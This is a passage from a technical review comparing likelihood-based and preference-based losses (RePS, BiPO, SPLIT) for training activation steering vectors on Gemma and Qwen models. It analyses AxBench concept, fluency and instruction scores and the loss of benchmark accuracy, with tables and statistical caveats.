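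Prompt-only steering works with either loss, since the backward pass sums the gradients over four prompt tokens instead of all tokens. Bao and colleagues used joint training to compare prompt-only steering with steering at all tokens, and prompt-only steering had the higher overall score for each loss on each model. They found that steering the first two and last two prompt tokens worked best, but their search over positions used only steered responses, without the neutral ones that a preference loss needs. That result therefore applies to the likelihood loss, and other positions might work better for a preference loss.

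## Does preference training induce concepts more strongly?

The largest comparison of the two kinds of loss is an AxBench experiment by Wu, Yu and colleagues on four Gemma models. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained directions for all four sets of 500 concepts. On Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, they only had enough compute for 100 concepts, all from the Gemma-2-9B layer-20 set. They trained steering vectors, LoRA edits and LoReFT edits, and gave each combination of edit and loss the same number of tuning runs, 72 on Gemma-2 and 168 on Gemma-3. BiPO did so badly on Gemma-2 that they didn't try it on Gemma-3.

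They also tested a prompting baseline, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept in the answer. This instruction goes before the user's request.

### Overall scores by loss and edit

These are the average overall scores, out of 2:

| Edit and loss | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
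| Vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| LoRA, likelihood | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoReFT, likelihood | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | (0.129) |
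| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | (0.436) |
| LoReFT, BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

(LoRA and LoReFT act at four fixed layers, so for them the layer in the heading identifies only the set of concepts.)

With steering vectors, RePS scored higher than the likelihood loss on all six sets, by 0.04 to 0.10 on Gemma-2 and by 0.01 to 0.04 on Gemma-3. With LoRA, it scored higher by 0.05 to 0.09 on Gemma-2 and by less than 0.01 on Gemma-3.

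With LoReFT, the likelihood loss scored higher than RePS on the layer-10 concepts of Gemma-2-2B (0.768 to 0.758) and on Gemma-3-12B (0.714 to 0.651), although Wu, Yu and colleagues describe RePS as consistently better for all three edits. On the other three Gemma-2 sets, RePS scored higher by at most 0.035.

The LoReFT scores for Gemma-3-27B, in brackets, show the widest gap between the two losses, but they are unreliable. In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers list no tuned settings for LoReFT at this size and say they excluded it because reasonable performance would have taken an impractical number of tuning runs. The score of 0.129 probably comes from a set-up that failed to train. Without this pair, RePS wins 15 of the 17 comparisons.

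The type of edit often matters more than the loss. On the layer-20 concepts of Gemma-2-2B, switching from a vector to LoRA under likelihood training raises the score by 0.155, while keeping the vector and switching its loss to RePS raises it by 0.038. Prompting also still scores much higher on every model except the smallest. RePS closes 36% of the gap between the likelihood-trained vector and prompting on the layer-20 concepts of Gemma-2-9B, but only 4% on Gemma-3-12B and 13% on Gemma-3-27B.

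Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that RePS leads by less on Gemma-3 because the longer tuning search there helped every method. They also changed the training instructions for Gemma-3 and raised the answer limit from 128 to 768 tokens, so the smaller leads don't show that preference training matters less in larger models.

### BiPO's low scores

BiPO is also a preference loss, but it scored far below the likelihood loss with every edit, so any advantage is specific to RePS and its close relatives.

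The comparison is unfair to BiPO's steering vectors because they were trained without factor sampling. AxBench's original likelihood-trained vector, also trained with a fixed factor of 1, scored 0.072 on the layer-10 concepts of Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on the layer-20 concepts of Gemma-2-9B. BiPO scored higher on the same sets, at 0.199 and 0.217, although AxBench's vector had other disadvantages. Training BiPO vectors with sampled factors would be a fairer test.

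The fixed factor is a much weaker explanation for BiPO's low LoReFT scores. The sampled factors for LoReFT average 1.1, so training at 1 gives an edit of about the usual strength. AxBench's original LoReFT edits were trained with the likelihood loss before Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced factor sampling. They scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on the four Gemma-2 sets, while BiPO's scored between 0.07 and 0.08. The two papers' separate tuning is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

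An appendix to *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes a DPO-based method modelled on BiPO. The method's results were consistent with Wu, Yu and colleagues' observations, which makes a coding error a less likely explanation for BiPO's low scores. The early fading of BiPO's training signal is still a plausible explanation.

### Noise and tuning

Scores vary widely between concepts. Bao and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.32 and 0.40 for their trained vectors, compared with about 0.23 for prompting. In one set-up, which used likelihood-trained vectors in Gemma-2-2B, eight of the ten lowest-scoring concepts came from code and two from mathematics. Seven of the ten, including "end-of-comment markers in code", scored zero.

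These figures give a rough idea of which leads are too large to be chance. With a standard deviation of 0.38, an average over 500 concepts has a standard error of 0.017, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.024. With 100 concepts, the standard error of the difference is 0.054.

| Set of concepts | RePS vector's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.093 | 3.9 |
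| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.038 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.104 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.041 | 0.8 |

The calculation treats the two averages as independent. Both losses were tested on the same concepts, so the true standard errors are probably smaller and the leads somewhat more reliable. Even so, the evidence for RePS is strong on two sets, suggestive on two more and very weak on Gemma-3. The likelihood loss leads with LoReFT on Gemma-3-12B by only 1.2 standard errors, which is also weak evidence.

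Wu, Yu and colleagues checked how much repeat runs varied because their development set was so small, and found that runs could differ by 0.05. If that figure comes from the set's three concepts, it is too strict a threshold for comparing averages over 500 concepts. Their use of a single random seed is also less of a concern for these averages, because each concept has its own vector and most of the random variation in training and sampling averages out over hundreds of vectors.

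Luck in tuning doesn't average out, because all the vectors in a set share the same settings. If the search picks a poor learning rate for one loss, it worsens all 500 scores. The search used three concepts, so it could easily have picked a slightly worse setting.

For vectors on Gemma-2, Wu, Yu and colleagues also searched for the best settings at only some layers, namely 7, 9 and 10 of the 2B model and 16, 20 and 24 of the 9B model. They then used those settings at the other layers. The RePS vectors have their two largest leads, 0.093 and 0.104, at searched layers, and lead by less than half as much at the others. RePS may benefit more from careful tuning, or the losses may differ less at later layers.

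Equal budgets also don't guarantee that each loss was tested at its best settings. For vectors in Gemma-2-2B, the likelihood loss did best with the fewest rounds, the lower learning rate and the larger batch size, so even less training might have worked better. In Gemma-2-9B, RePS did best with the most training allowed, so more might have helped.

Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS-trained vectors to choose the three development concepts, which could favor RePS more directly. The concepts come from the layer-20 set for Gemma-2-9B, where the RePS vector also has its largest lead. Bao and colleagues tuned on the same three concepts, so their replication doesn't remove this possible bias. Cheng and colleagues avoided both the judge and such a development set by choosing each refusal vector by its own loss on validation examples, though a lower validation loss doesn't guarantee stronger steering.

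A judge that gives longer answers higher scores could also favor one loss over the other. When Wu, Yu and colleagues prompted Gemma models to include a concept, scores rose with the length limit for almost every model, and Bao and colleagues also suspect that the judge favors longer answers. But RePS has its clearest leads on Gemma-2, where answers stop at 128 tokens and can't differ much in length. Its leads shrink on Gemma-3, where a 768-token limit leaves far more room for length to affect scores. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason RePS scores higher, although comparing the average answer lengths for each loss would give better evidence.

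### A replication with learned steering factors

Bao and colleagues compared the losses on Gemma-2 and on Qwen2.5-32B, using 100 concepts for Qwen. For the joint training and prompt-only steering results, they used their own preference loss, which has only the positive half of RePS.

| Model and training | Likelihood | Preference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sampled factors | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.093 |
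| Gemma-2-2B, joint training | 0.736 | 0.769 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt-only | 0.758 | 0.803 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-9B, sampled factors | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.104 |
| Gemma-2-9B, joint training | 0.821 | 0.886 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt-only | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sampled factors | 0.798 | 0.947 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, joint training | 0.919 | 0.982 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt-only | 1.049 | 1.102 | 0.053 |

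Bao and colleagues copied the Gemma-2 scores for sampled factors from Wu, Yu and colleagues, so only the Qwen row is a new comparison among these. Its gap of 0.149 is the largest of the three, which is evidence against the idea that preference training's advantage disappears in large models. But Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their settings for these Qwen baselines may not be the best.

The noisy choice of factors also makes the size of the Gemma-2-9B gap uncertain. Bao and colleagues' retrained RePS vectors averaged 0.877, close to the published 0.892. But their score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 depending on which five instructions determined the factors. The published likelihood score was 0.788, so the gap could have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.12.

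Joint training cuts the preference loss's average lead from 0.115 to 0.054, because likelihood scores rise by 0.076 on average and preference scores by only 0.014. So about half of the original lead seems to depend on how the steering factor is handled, rather than on the loss alone.

The noisy choice of factors after training doesn't explain why the likelihood loss gains more from joint training. Bao and colleagues scored the Qwen vectors with the best factor for all ten test instructions, which removes the penalty for a poor choice. The likelihood score rose from 0.798 to 0.952 and the RePS score from 0.947 to 1.138, so the gap widened from 0.149 to 0.186. The improvement under joint training more likely comes from the training itself. A likelihood-trained vector may lose more performance when it must work at many strengths, or the new settings may suit it better.

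Two features of the design could also have narrowed the gap. Bao and colleagues used only the Gemma-2 layers where RePS vectors had their two largest leads, and if luck had inflated those leads, a new comparison would tend to find smaller ones. They also left out the negative half of RePS, which may contribute to steering. Joint training with the full loss would separate the effect of the missing half from that of the learned factor.

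Preference training still scores higher in all six comparisons with learned factors, by 0.033 to 0.065. Most of these gaps are between one and two standard errors, but it would be surprising for all six to go in the same direction by chance. The preference scores also vary slightly less between concepts in all six comparisons.

More training updates don't explain all of these leads. On Gemma-2, Bao and colleagues fixed the batch size at 12 for the likelihood loss and 6 for the preference loss, so preference-trained vectors got twice as many updates per round. But with the best settings for prompt-only vectors in Qwen, the preference loss scored 0.053 higher after 72 updates than the likelihood loss did after 144, although its learning rate was twice as high.

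A gap of about 0.05 is smaller than the effect of some other choices, such as which tokens to steer. Likelihood-trained vectors that steer only four prompt tokens scored 0.758 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.756 for RePS vectors with sampled factors, and 1.049 on Qwen, compared with 0.947. On Qwen, steering only those four tokens therefore improved the score more than switching to a preference loss and steering every token.

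It is also unclear whether the contrast between responses produces the remaining gap. If the weight β⁺ uses summed log-probabilities, RePS would be close to a likelihood loss, and perhaps Bao and colleagues' version of it would be too.

### Concept scores

The overall score can't separate stronger concepts from less damage, but Bao and colleagues also give concept, instruction and fluency scores for both losses on a harder test, with vectors for 50 concepts from their joint-training experiments. The prompts are mathematics problems that follow five worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, and the model may write up to 512 tokens. In each cell, the likelihood score comes first and the preference score second:

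| Model and tokens steered | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, all tokens | 1.18, 1.42 | 1.09, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.66, 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all tokens | 0.96, 1.35 | 1.32, 1.08 | 0.99, 0.85 | 0.64, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all tokens | 1.02, 1.28 | 1.19, 1.12 | 1.19, 1.23 | 0.75, 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt-only | 0.33, 0.36 | 1.94, 1.93 | 1.08, 1.09 | 0.36, 0.39 |
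| Gemma-2-9B, prompt-only | 0.51, 0.61 | 1.97, 1.91 | 1.21, 1.15 | 0.49, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt-only | 1.02, 1.02 | 1.91, 1.92 | 1.28, 1.31 | 1.04, 1.08 |

When the vectors act on every token, preference training raises the concept score by 0.24 to 0.39, much more than it raises the overall score. This is the most direct evidence that preference-trained vectors express concepts more strongly. But the instruction score falls on all three models, by 0.22, 0.24 and 0.06. A likelihood-trained vector with a higher steering factor might well show the same pattern, because stronger steering usually makes the output express the concept more and follow the instruction less. Under joint training, each loss can produce a different steering strength, so this test doesn't compare the directions at equal strength.

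With prompt-only steering, the two losses produce much closer concept scores, and on Qwen the scores are practically equal. It's unclear why the difference nearly disappears. With either loss, four edited tokens at the ends of a 1,000-token prompt have little influence on the two Gemma models, but they influence Qwen a lot.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could overcome a contrary request. They had gpt-4o-mini rewrite AlpacaEval instructions to forbid the concept. For example, a request for places to visit in November became a request that also ruled out any reference to night-time. A steering prompt scored at most 0.13 overall against these instructions, while the vectors did much better. The table again gives the likelihood score first and the preference score second:

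| Tokens steered and strength | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, learned factor | 0.59, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| All tokens, 80% of the factor | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.51 | 0.67, 0.72 |
| All tokens, 50% of the factor | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.14 |
| Prompt-only, learned factor | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.78 |

The preference-trained vectors score higher in most cells, but small changes in strength affect the score more than the choice of loss does. At 80% of their learned factors, they score well below the full-strength likelihood-trained vectors on all three models. If the score changes linearly between 80% and 100%, reducing the preference-trained vectors' factors by about 10% on Gemma-2-2B, 3% on Gemma-2-9B and 1% on Qwen would eliminate their lead.

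The preference-trained vectors also lose more benchmark accuracy at full strength on the two Gemma models, so a fairer test would compare the losses at equal damage. Bao and colleagues' figures allow a rough version. Interpolating between the three strengths gives the preference vectors' scores at the point where they keep the same average accuracy as the likelihood vectors:

| Strength of the likelihood vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
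|---|---|---|---|
| Learned factor | 0.59, 0.37 | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.91, 0.91 |
| 80% of the factor | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.37 | 0.67, 0.63 |

At equal damage, the preference-trained vectors do not consistently score higher than the likelihood-trained ones. They score lower on both Gemma models when the likelihood vectors are applied at full strength, and about the same in the other comparisons. These estimates use three strengths per vector and 50 concepts, and the score may not change evenly between those strengths. They also use the overall score under attack, which mixes concept expression with answer quality. Concept scores on ordinary requests, measured at many steering factors for both losses, would give a much better estimate of which direction induces the concept more strongly for the same damage.

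## Does preference training cause fewer side effects?

A steered model can write less fluently, stray from the request, or lose abilities unrelated to the concept. These side effects can occur separately. For example, a model can write a fluent paragraph about casinos that ignores the question, or address the question fluently but give the wrong number. AxBench scores fluency and instruction-following, but detecting lost abilities requires separate tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

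### Fluency and instruction-following

On the mathematics problems in the last section, preference training had no consistent effect on fluency. For vectors that act on every token, Bao and colleagues' fluency scores average 1.02 across the three models with the likelihood loss and 1.01 with the preference loss. Preference training gave slightly higher fluency on two models and lower fluency on Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the instruction scores but raised the concept scores.

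A model can express a concept strongly and still follow the instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting and the preference-trained vectors had similar concept scores (1.33 and 1.35), but prompting had a higher instruction score (1.98, compared with 1.08).

The experiments in *Why Steering Works* are more favourable to preference training. The researchers trained edits for ten AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B with the likelihood loss and with RePS. Besides vectors and LoRA edits, they tried retraining one full weight matrix. Each cell gives the concept score and then the overall score:

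| Model and edit | Likelihood | RePS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, vector | 1.70, 1.45 | 1.70, 1.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 1.76, 1.52 | 1.74, 1.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full matrix | 1.66, 1.45 | 1.78, 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vector | 1.58, 1.58 | 1.74, 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 1.49, 1.32 | 1.49, 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full matrix | 1.54, 1.13 | 1.69, 1.42 |

For Gemma vectors and for LoRA in both models, RePS's concept score was equal to or slightly lower than the likelihood loss's, but its overall score was 0.08 to 0.13 higher. This is probably because RePS did less damage to fluency or instruction-following.

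Two methods with the same average concept score can still have different average overall scores. If the other two scores are always 2, two answers with concept scores of 2 and 0 have an average overall score of 1.0, while two answers with concept scores of 1 have an average of 1.5. RePS may therefore have gained in overall score by expressing the concept more evenly across answers.

The test was also small, with eight instructions for each of the ten concepts, so each average covers 80 answers. If the overall scores of single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the three leads are only 1.1 to 1.7 standard errors. The instructions came from the same pool as the training data instead of AlpacaEval, and even the unsteered Gemma model had a concept score of 0.48. These results are still the best evidence that preference training damages the text less at a given concept strength, but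 a larger test could easily overturn them.

### Failure at high steering factors

Vectors trained with the two losses fail in different ways when the steering factor is too high. Wu, Yu and colleagues steered a model towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences with a factor of 40, then asked it which herbs to dry. The model named no herbs with either vector. With the preference-trained (RePS) vector, it wrote broken sentences with recognisable phrases, such as "to create a joyful setting". With the likelihood-trained vector, it wrote mostly single words and commas, as in "joyful, delightful, while, is, delightful".

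Wu, Yu and colleagues report the same pattern for all their concepts. They suggest that RePS vectors encode directions for whole sequences, while likelihood-trained vectors encode directions closer to individual words.

A simpler explanation is that the same factor produces edits of different sizes because the learned vectors differ in length. Their lengths range from roughly 20 to 30, so a factor of 40 gives an edit of length 800 with one vector and 1,200 with another. If the likelihood-trained vectors were usually longer, their text would break down at lower factors for that reason alone. Samples at several factors would show whether their text also goes through a stage of broken phrases before it is reduced to single words.

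The judge's fluency scores follow similar trends for both losses as the factor rises. The judge can give only 0, 1 or 2, so it may well give 0 to both kinds of broken text. The difference between them also matters little on AxBench, because factor selection would reject a setting that produces either kind.

### Lost knowledge and arithmetic

Bao and colleagues tested general ability with tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, 100-question versions of the MMLU knowledge test and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They averaged accuracy over vectors for 50 concepts. Where a cell has two numbers, the likelihood loss comes first and the preference loss second. All numbers are percentages:

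| Steering | tinyMMLU, Gemma-2-2B | tinyMMLU, Gemma-2-9B | tinyMMLU, Qwen2.5-32B | tinyGSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | tinyGSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | tinyGSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 53.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| All tokens, learned factor | 41.5, 37.8 | 54.2, 41.3 | 41.1, 39.2 | 10.7, 5.6 | 8.6, 4.2 | 6.6, 6.9 |
| All tokens, 80% of the factor | 40.8, 36.9 | 67.2, 60.3 | 51.5, 49.0 | 16.7, 10.7 | 32.4, 20.8 | 32.7, 25.9 |
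| All tokens, 50% of the factor | 50.8, 49.5 | 71.4, 67.7 | 62.7, 62.1 | 33.6, 28.4 | 75.2, 59.1 | 82.0, 77.6 |
| Prompt-only | 52.9, 51.3 | 55.4, 56.2 | 58.4, 59.2 | 50.5, 50.3 | 68.4, 66.8 | 78.2, 79.2 |

When applied at full strength to every token, vectors trained with either loss leave the models almost unable to solve the arithmetic problems. On the two Gemma models, preference-trained vectors reduce accuracy more than likelihood-trained ones, by 2.3 to 4.9 standard errors, estimated from how much accuracy varies between concepts. On Qwen, the two losses differ by less than one standard error on both tests.

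The small gaps on tinyGSM8K at full strength are partly a floor effect, since accuracy can't fall much further. At half strength, the preference-trained vectors score 5 points lower on Gemma-2-2B, 16 lower on Gemma-2-9B and 4 lower on Qwen. They score lower in all 12 comparisons at reduced strength.

On Gemma-2-9B, the damage also varies more between concepts with preference training. At full strength, the standard deviation of tinyMMLU accuracy is 17.1 points across the preference-trained vectors and 7.6 across the likelihood-trained ones, so some preference-trained vectors must do much more damage than average.

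Part of the drop on tinyGSM8K comes from how Bao and colleagues scored the answers. They required the correct number to appear in the answer, so a program that would compute it didn't count. In one example, they steered Qwen towards programming constructs and asked for the price of a sandwich order with a delivery fee and a tip. The model wrote Python code that would have computed the right total, but didn't state it. On tinyMMLU they were more lenient and accepted the content of the right option without its letter.

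Coding concepts can't account for most of the loss, though, because they make up about a quarter of AxBench. Even if every vector for a coding concept scored zero and the others did no damage, Qwen's accuracy would still be about 73%.

Some preference-trained vectors do less damage than this. The persona vectors that Cao and colleagues trained with BiPO left MMLU accuracy essentially unchanged at normal strength. But those vectors had only moderate effects on behaviour, and text that expresses a persona such as power-seeking is much less unusual than an answer about accounting that brings up gambling.

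Prompt-only steering raises accuracy on tinyGSM8K, an arithmetic test, by 40 to 72 points over full-strength steering at every token. With prompt-only steering, the two losses differ by at most 1.6 points on either test. On the Gemma models, part of the improvement comes from weaker steering, since their concept scores on the tinyGSM8K problems were only 0.33 to 0.61.

Weaker steering doesn't explain the result on Qwen. With the likelihood loss, the concept score on the mathematics problems was 1.02 whether the vector acted on every token or only on the prompt, but accuracy was 6.6% in the first case and 78.2% in the second. The concept score and accuracy come from the same answers, so this comparison holds concept strength nearly constant.

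### Comparing the losses at equal strength

Bao and colleagues did not match the two losses for concept strength, so the preference-trained vectors may do more damage simply because they steer harder. Accuracy is very sensitive to strength. On Gemma-2-9B, cutting the likelihood-trained vectors' factors by 20% raises accuracy by 13 points on tinyMMLU and 24 on tinyGSM8K. At full strength, the accuracy gap between the two losses on this model is 13 points on tinyMMLU and 4 on tinyGSM8K.

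The results on requests that forbid the concept allow a rough correction. Bao and colleagues found that on this test, a lower factor preserves accuracy but makes the vector worse at overriding the request. For the likelihood-trained vectors on Gemma-2-9B, halving the factor raises average accuracy on the two benchmarks from 31% to 73% but lowers the overall score under attack from 0.79 to 0.12.

The last section interpolated between the three strengths to compare resistance at equal accuracy. The same method gives the preference-trained vectors' accuracy at equal resistance, shown second in each cell after the likelihood-trained vectors' accuracy:

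| Strength of the likelihood vector | Test | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned factor | tinyMMLU | 41.5, 37.4 | 54.2, 44.5 | 41.1, 39.7 |
| Learned factor | tinyGSM8K | 10.7, 8.1 | 8.6, 7.0 | 6.6, 7.9 |
| 80% of the factor | tinyMMLU | 40.8, 41.1 | 67.2, 64.3 | 51.5, 50.2 |
| 80% of the factor | tinyGSM8K | 16.7, 16.6 | 32.4, 41.5 | 32.7, 30.5 |

Most differences are now small. The likelihood loss is ahead by 10 points in one cell on Gemma-2-9B, and the preference loss is ahead by 9 points in another. No other gap is larger than about 4 points. At equal resistance, the results show no sign that preference training generally protects ability, and only weak evidence that it does more harm.

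This estimate, like the earlier one, is crude because it uses only three steering strengths per vector and a score that mixes concept expression with answer quality.

Prompt-only vectors allow a comparison without interpolation, since the two losses preserve almost the same accuracy. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy on Gemma-2-2B is 51.7% with the likelihood loss and 50.8% with the preference loss, compared with 61.9% and 61.5% on Gemma-2-9B, and 68.3% and 69.2% on Qwen. The preference-trained vectors resist contrary requests slightly better on all three models, by 0.02 to 0.07, but each difference is within one standard error.

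The effect of position is much larger. On Qwen, vectors trained with the likelihood loss score 0.71 under attack with prompt-only steering and 0.67 with full-sequence steering at 80% strength. Yet average accuracy is 68% with prompt-only steering and 42% with full-sequence steering. Prompting preserves accuracy best, at 79%, but scores only 0.13 under attack.

A proper test would measure all three AxBench scores and the accuracy on the same answers at many steering factors, then compare the training objectives at the same concept score, such as 1.0. Matching the factors or the vector lengths wouldn't be enough, because two edits of the same length can express a concept to very different degrees.

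Part of this test needs no new training, because Bao and colleagues have already generated tinyGSM8K answers at 80% and 50% strength. Judging those answers for the concept would give three points on each curve. For the vectors that act on every token, that means judging about 60,000 more answers. New runs between 50% and 80% would help most on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen, where arithmetic accuracy falls fastest in that range.

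### Measuring concept and damage separately

*Why Steering Works* proposes a way to measure concept strength and damage without a judge. The researchers take a pair of answers, one with the concept and one without, and compute the likelihood loss on each. Write *L*⁺ for the loss on the steered response and *L*⁻ for the loss on the neutral one. Their two measures are

$$\text{preference} = L^- - L^+, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{e^{-L^+} + e^{-L^-}}{1 - e^{-L^+} - e^{-L^-}}$$

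Preference is the log of how many times more probable the steered response is than the neutral one. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either response.

In the pair from earlier sections, the average losses per token are 2.5 for the steered response and 1.0 for the neutral one, so preference is −1.5 and utility is −0.2. If steering swaps the two losses, preference rises to 1.5 and utility stays the same. If steering damages the text and raises both losses by 1, preference stays at −1.5 and utility falls to −1.6.

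The example averages losses per token, which the researchers suggest for responses of different lengths. Summing them instead gives losses of 150 and 40 and a utility of almost exactly −40, so utility depends almost entirely on the neutral response. A preference loss is partly meant to make that response less probable, but this would then count as damage. Neither version gives credit for good answers other than the two in the pair.

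RePS and the likelihood loss produced similarly shaped preference and utility curves when the researchers varied the steering factor. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at small factors and then levelled off. Utility was highest near a factor of zero and declined as the factor grew in either direction. Preference training therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between preference and utility, although one loss could still reduce utility somewhat less than the other at a given level of preference.

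The researchers explain the decline by supposing that normal activations lie near a limited region, and that the later layers work less reliably as steering pushes the activations away from it. They model this loss of reliability with

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{\ell}\right)^{-p}$$

Here α₀ is the factor at which the steered activations are closest to the region, ℓ sets how far steering can go before reliability drops, and *p* sets how quickly it drops. The constants differ for positive and negative factors. In the model, utility is a constant multiple of *D* plus an offset, while preference also includes a term that grows with α before *D* reduces it.

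The curves fit the measurements with *R*² above 0.95 in most cases. But the utility curve has eight adjustable constants and the preference curve has nine, so a good fit to smooth data is weak evidence for the explanation behind the curves.

### SPLIT

The researchers used this analysis to design SPLIT, a loss intended to strengthen the concept while preserving utility:

$$L(v) = \lambda^+ L^+ + \lambda^- L^- + \gamma \max\big(0,\; \theta - (L^- - L^+)\big)$$

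The first two terms are likelihood losses on the steered and neutral responses. The third is a preference loss that has no effect once the steered response leads by the margin θ. The constants λ⁺, λ⁻ and γ set the weights.

Before the lead reaches θ, the formula simplifies to

$$L(v) = (\lambda^+ + \gamma)\,L^+ + (\lambda^- - \gamma)\,L^- + \gamma\theta$$

SPLIT is therefore a weighted combination of two likelihood losses, and the weights change when the lead reaches θ. If γ is larger than λ⁻, training first makes the neutral response less probable, then raises the probability of both responses once the lead reaches θ. If γ is smaller than λ⁻, the loss never pushes the neutral response's probability down.

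An invented setting with λ⁺ = λ⁻ = 1, γ = 2 and θ = 1 shows how SPLIT differs from the plain contrast *L*⁺ − *L*⁻:

| Outcome | *L*⁺ | *L*⁻ | Plain contrast | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Damage to both responses | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Steered response leads, but both are less probable | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| Steered response leads and is more probable | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

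Damage that affects both responses equally doesn't change the plain contrast, but it does increase the SPLIT loss. Likelihood displacement is still possible with SPLIT, since its loss falls from 8.5 to 7.0 when both responses become less probable. But the likelihood terms then push both probabilities back up, because a loss of 3.0 is much lower than 7.0.

In the AxBench test with 80 answers per average, SPLIT had a higher overall score than the likelihood loss in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.32. Its differences from RePS were more mixed:

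| Model and edit | Concept score, SPLIT minus RePS | Overall score, SPLIT minus RePS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, vector | 0.150 | 0.093 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 0.038 | −0.011 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full matrix | 0.075 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vector | 0.075 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full matrix | 0.013 | 0.016 |

SPLIT had a higher concept score than RePS in all six comparisons, but a higher overall score in only four, and two of those four leads are tiny. SPLIT's loss was designed to limit damage, so it is odd that its clearest benefit is stronger concepts. On Gemma, the LoRA and full-matrix edits trained with SPLIT may even have damaged the text slightly more than those trained with RePS.

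The two other tests in the comparison measured how well the edits induced psychopathic and power-seeking traits. Neither measured unrelated abilities, so the results don't show whether SPLIT would avoid the collapse on tinyGSM8K. SPLIT's likelihood terms protect only the abilities needed to produce the training responses, and 64 pairs of short answers about other subjects require little arithmetic.

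### Penalising changes elsewhere

A more direct way to protect unrelated abilities would be to penalise changes to the model's predictions on other texts:

$$L_{\text{total}}(v) = L(v) + \mu \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_v(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The sum covers tokens in texts the vector shouldn't affect, such as worked arithmetic problems, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If the unsteered model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and steering cuts this to 0.5, the penalty at that token is at least 0.37. *L*(*v*) could be either kind of loss, so the penalty isn't specific to preference training.

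Such a penalty suits a vector that should act only on certain requests, such as one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It suits AxBench less well, because there the concept should appear in every answer. If the model should mention gambling while solving an arithmetic problem, its predictions on arithmetic problems have to change, and the penalty would discourage the concept as well as the mistakes.

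Training on correct solutions that contain the concept would avoid this conflict. AxBench uses GSM8K problems to train vectors for mathematical concepts, so comparing these vectors' accuracy on tinyGSM8K with that of the other vectors would be an easy first check. But mathematical concepts make up less than a tenth of the benchmark, so only about four of 50 vectors would be for such concepts.

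## How similar the learned directions are, and what else they can do

The two losses could find different directions for the same concept, or nearly the same direction with different amounts of error. Steering scores can't settle this, because they depend on strength as well as direction. A more direct check is the cosine similarity of the trained vectors:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

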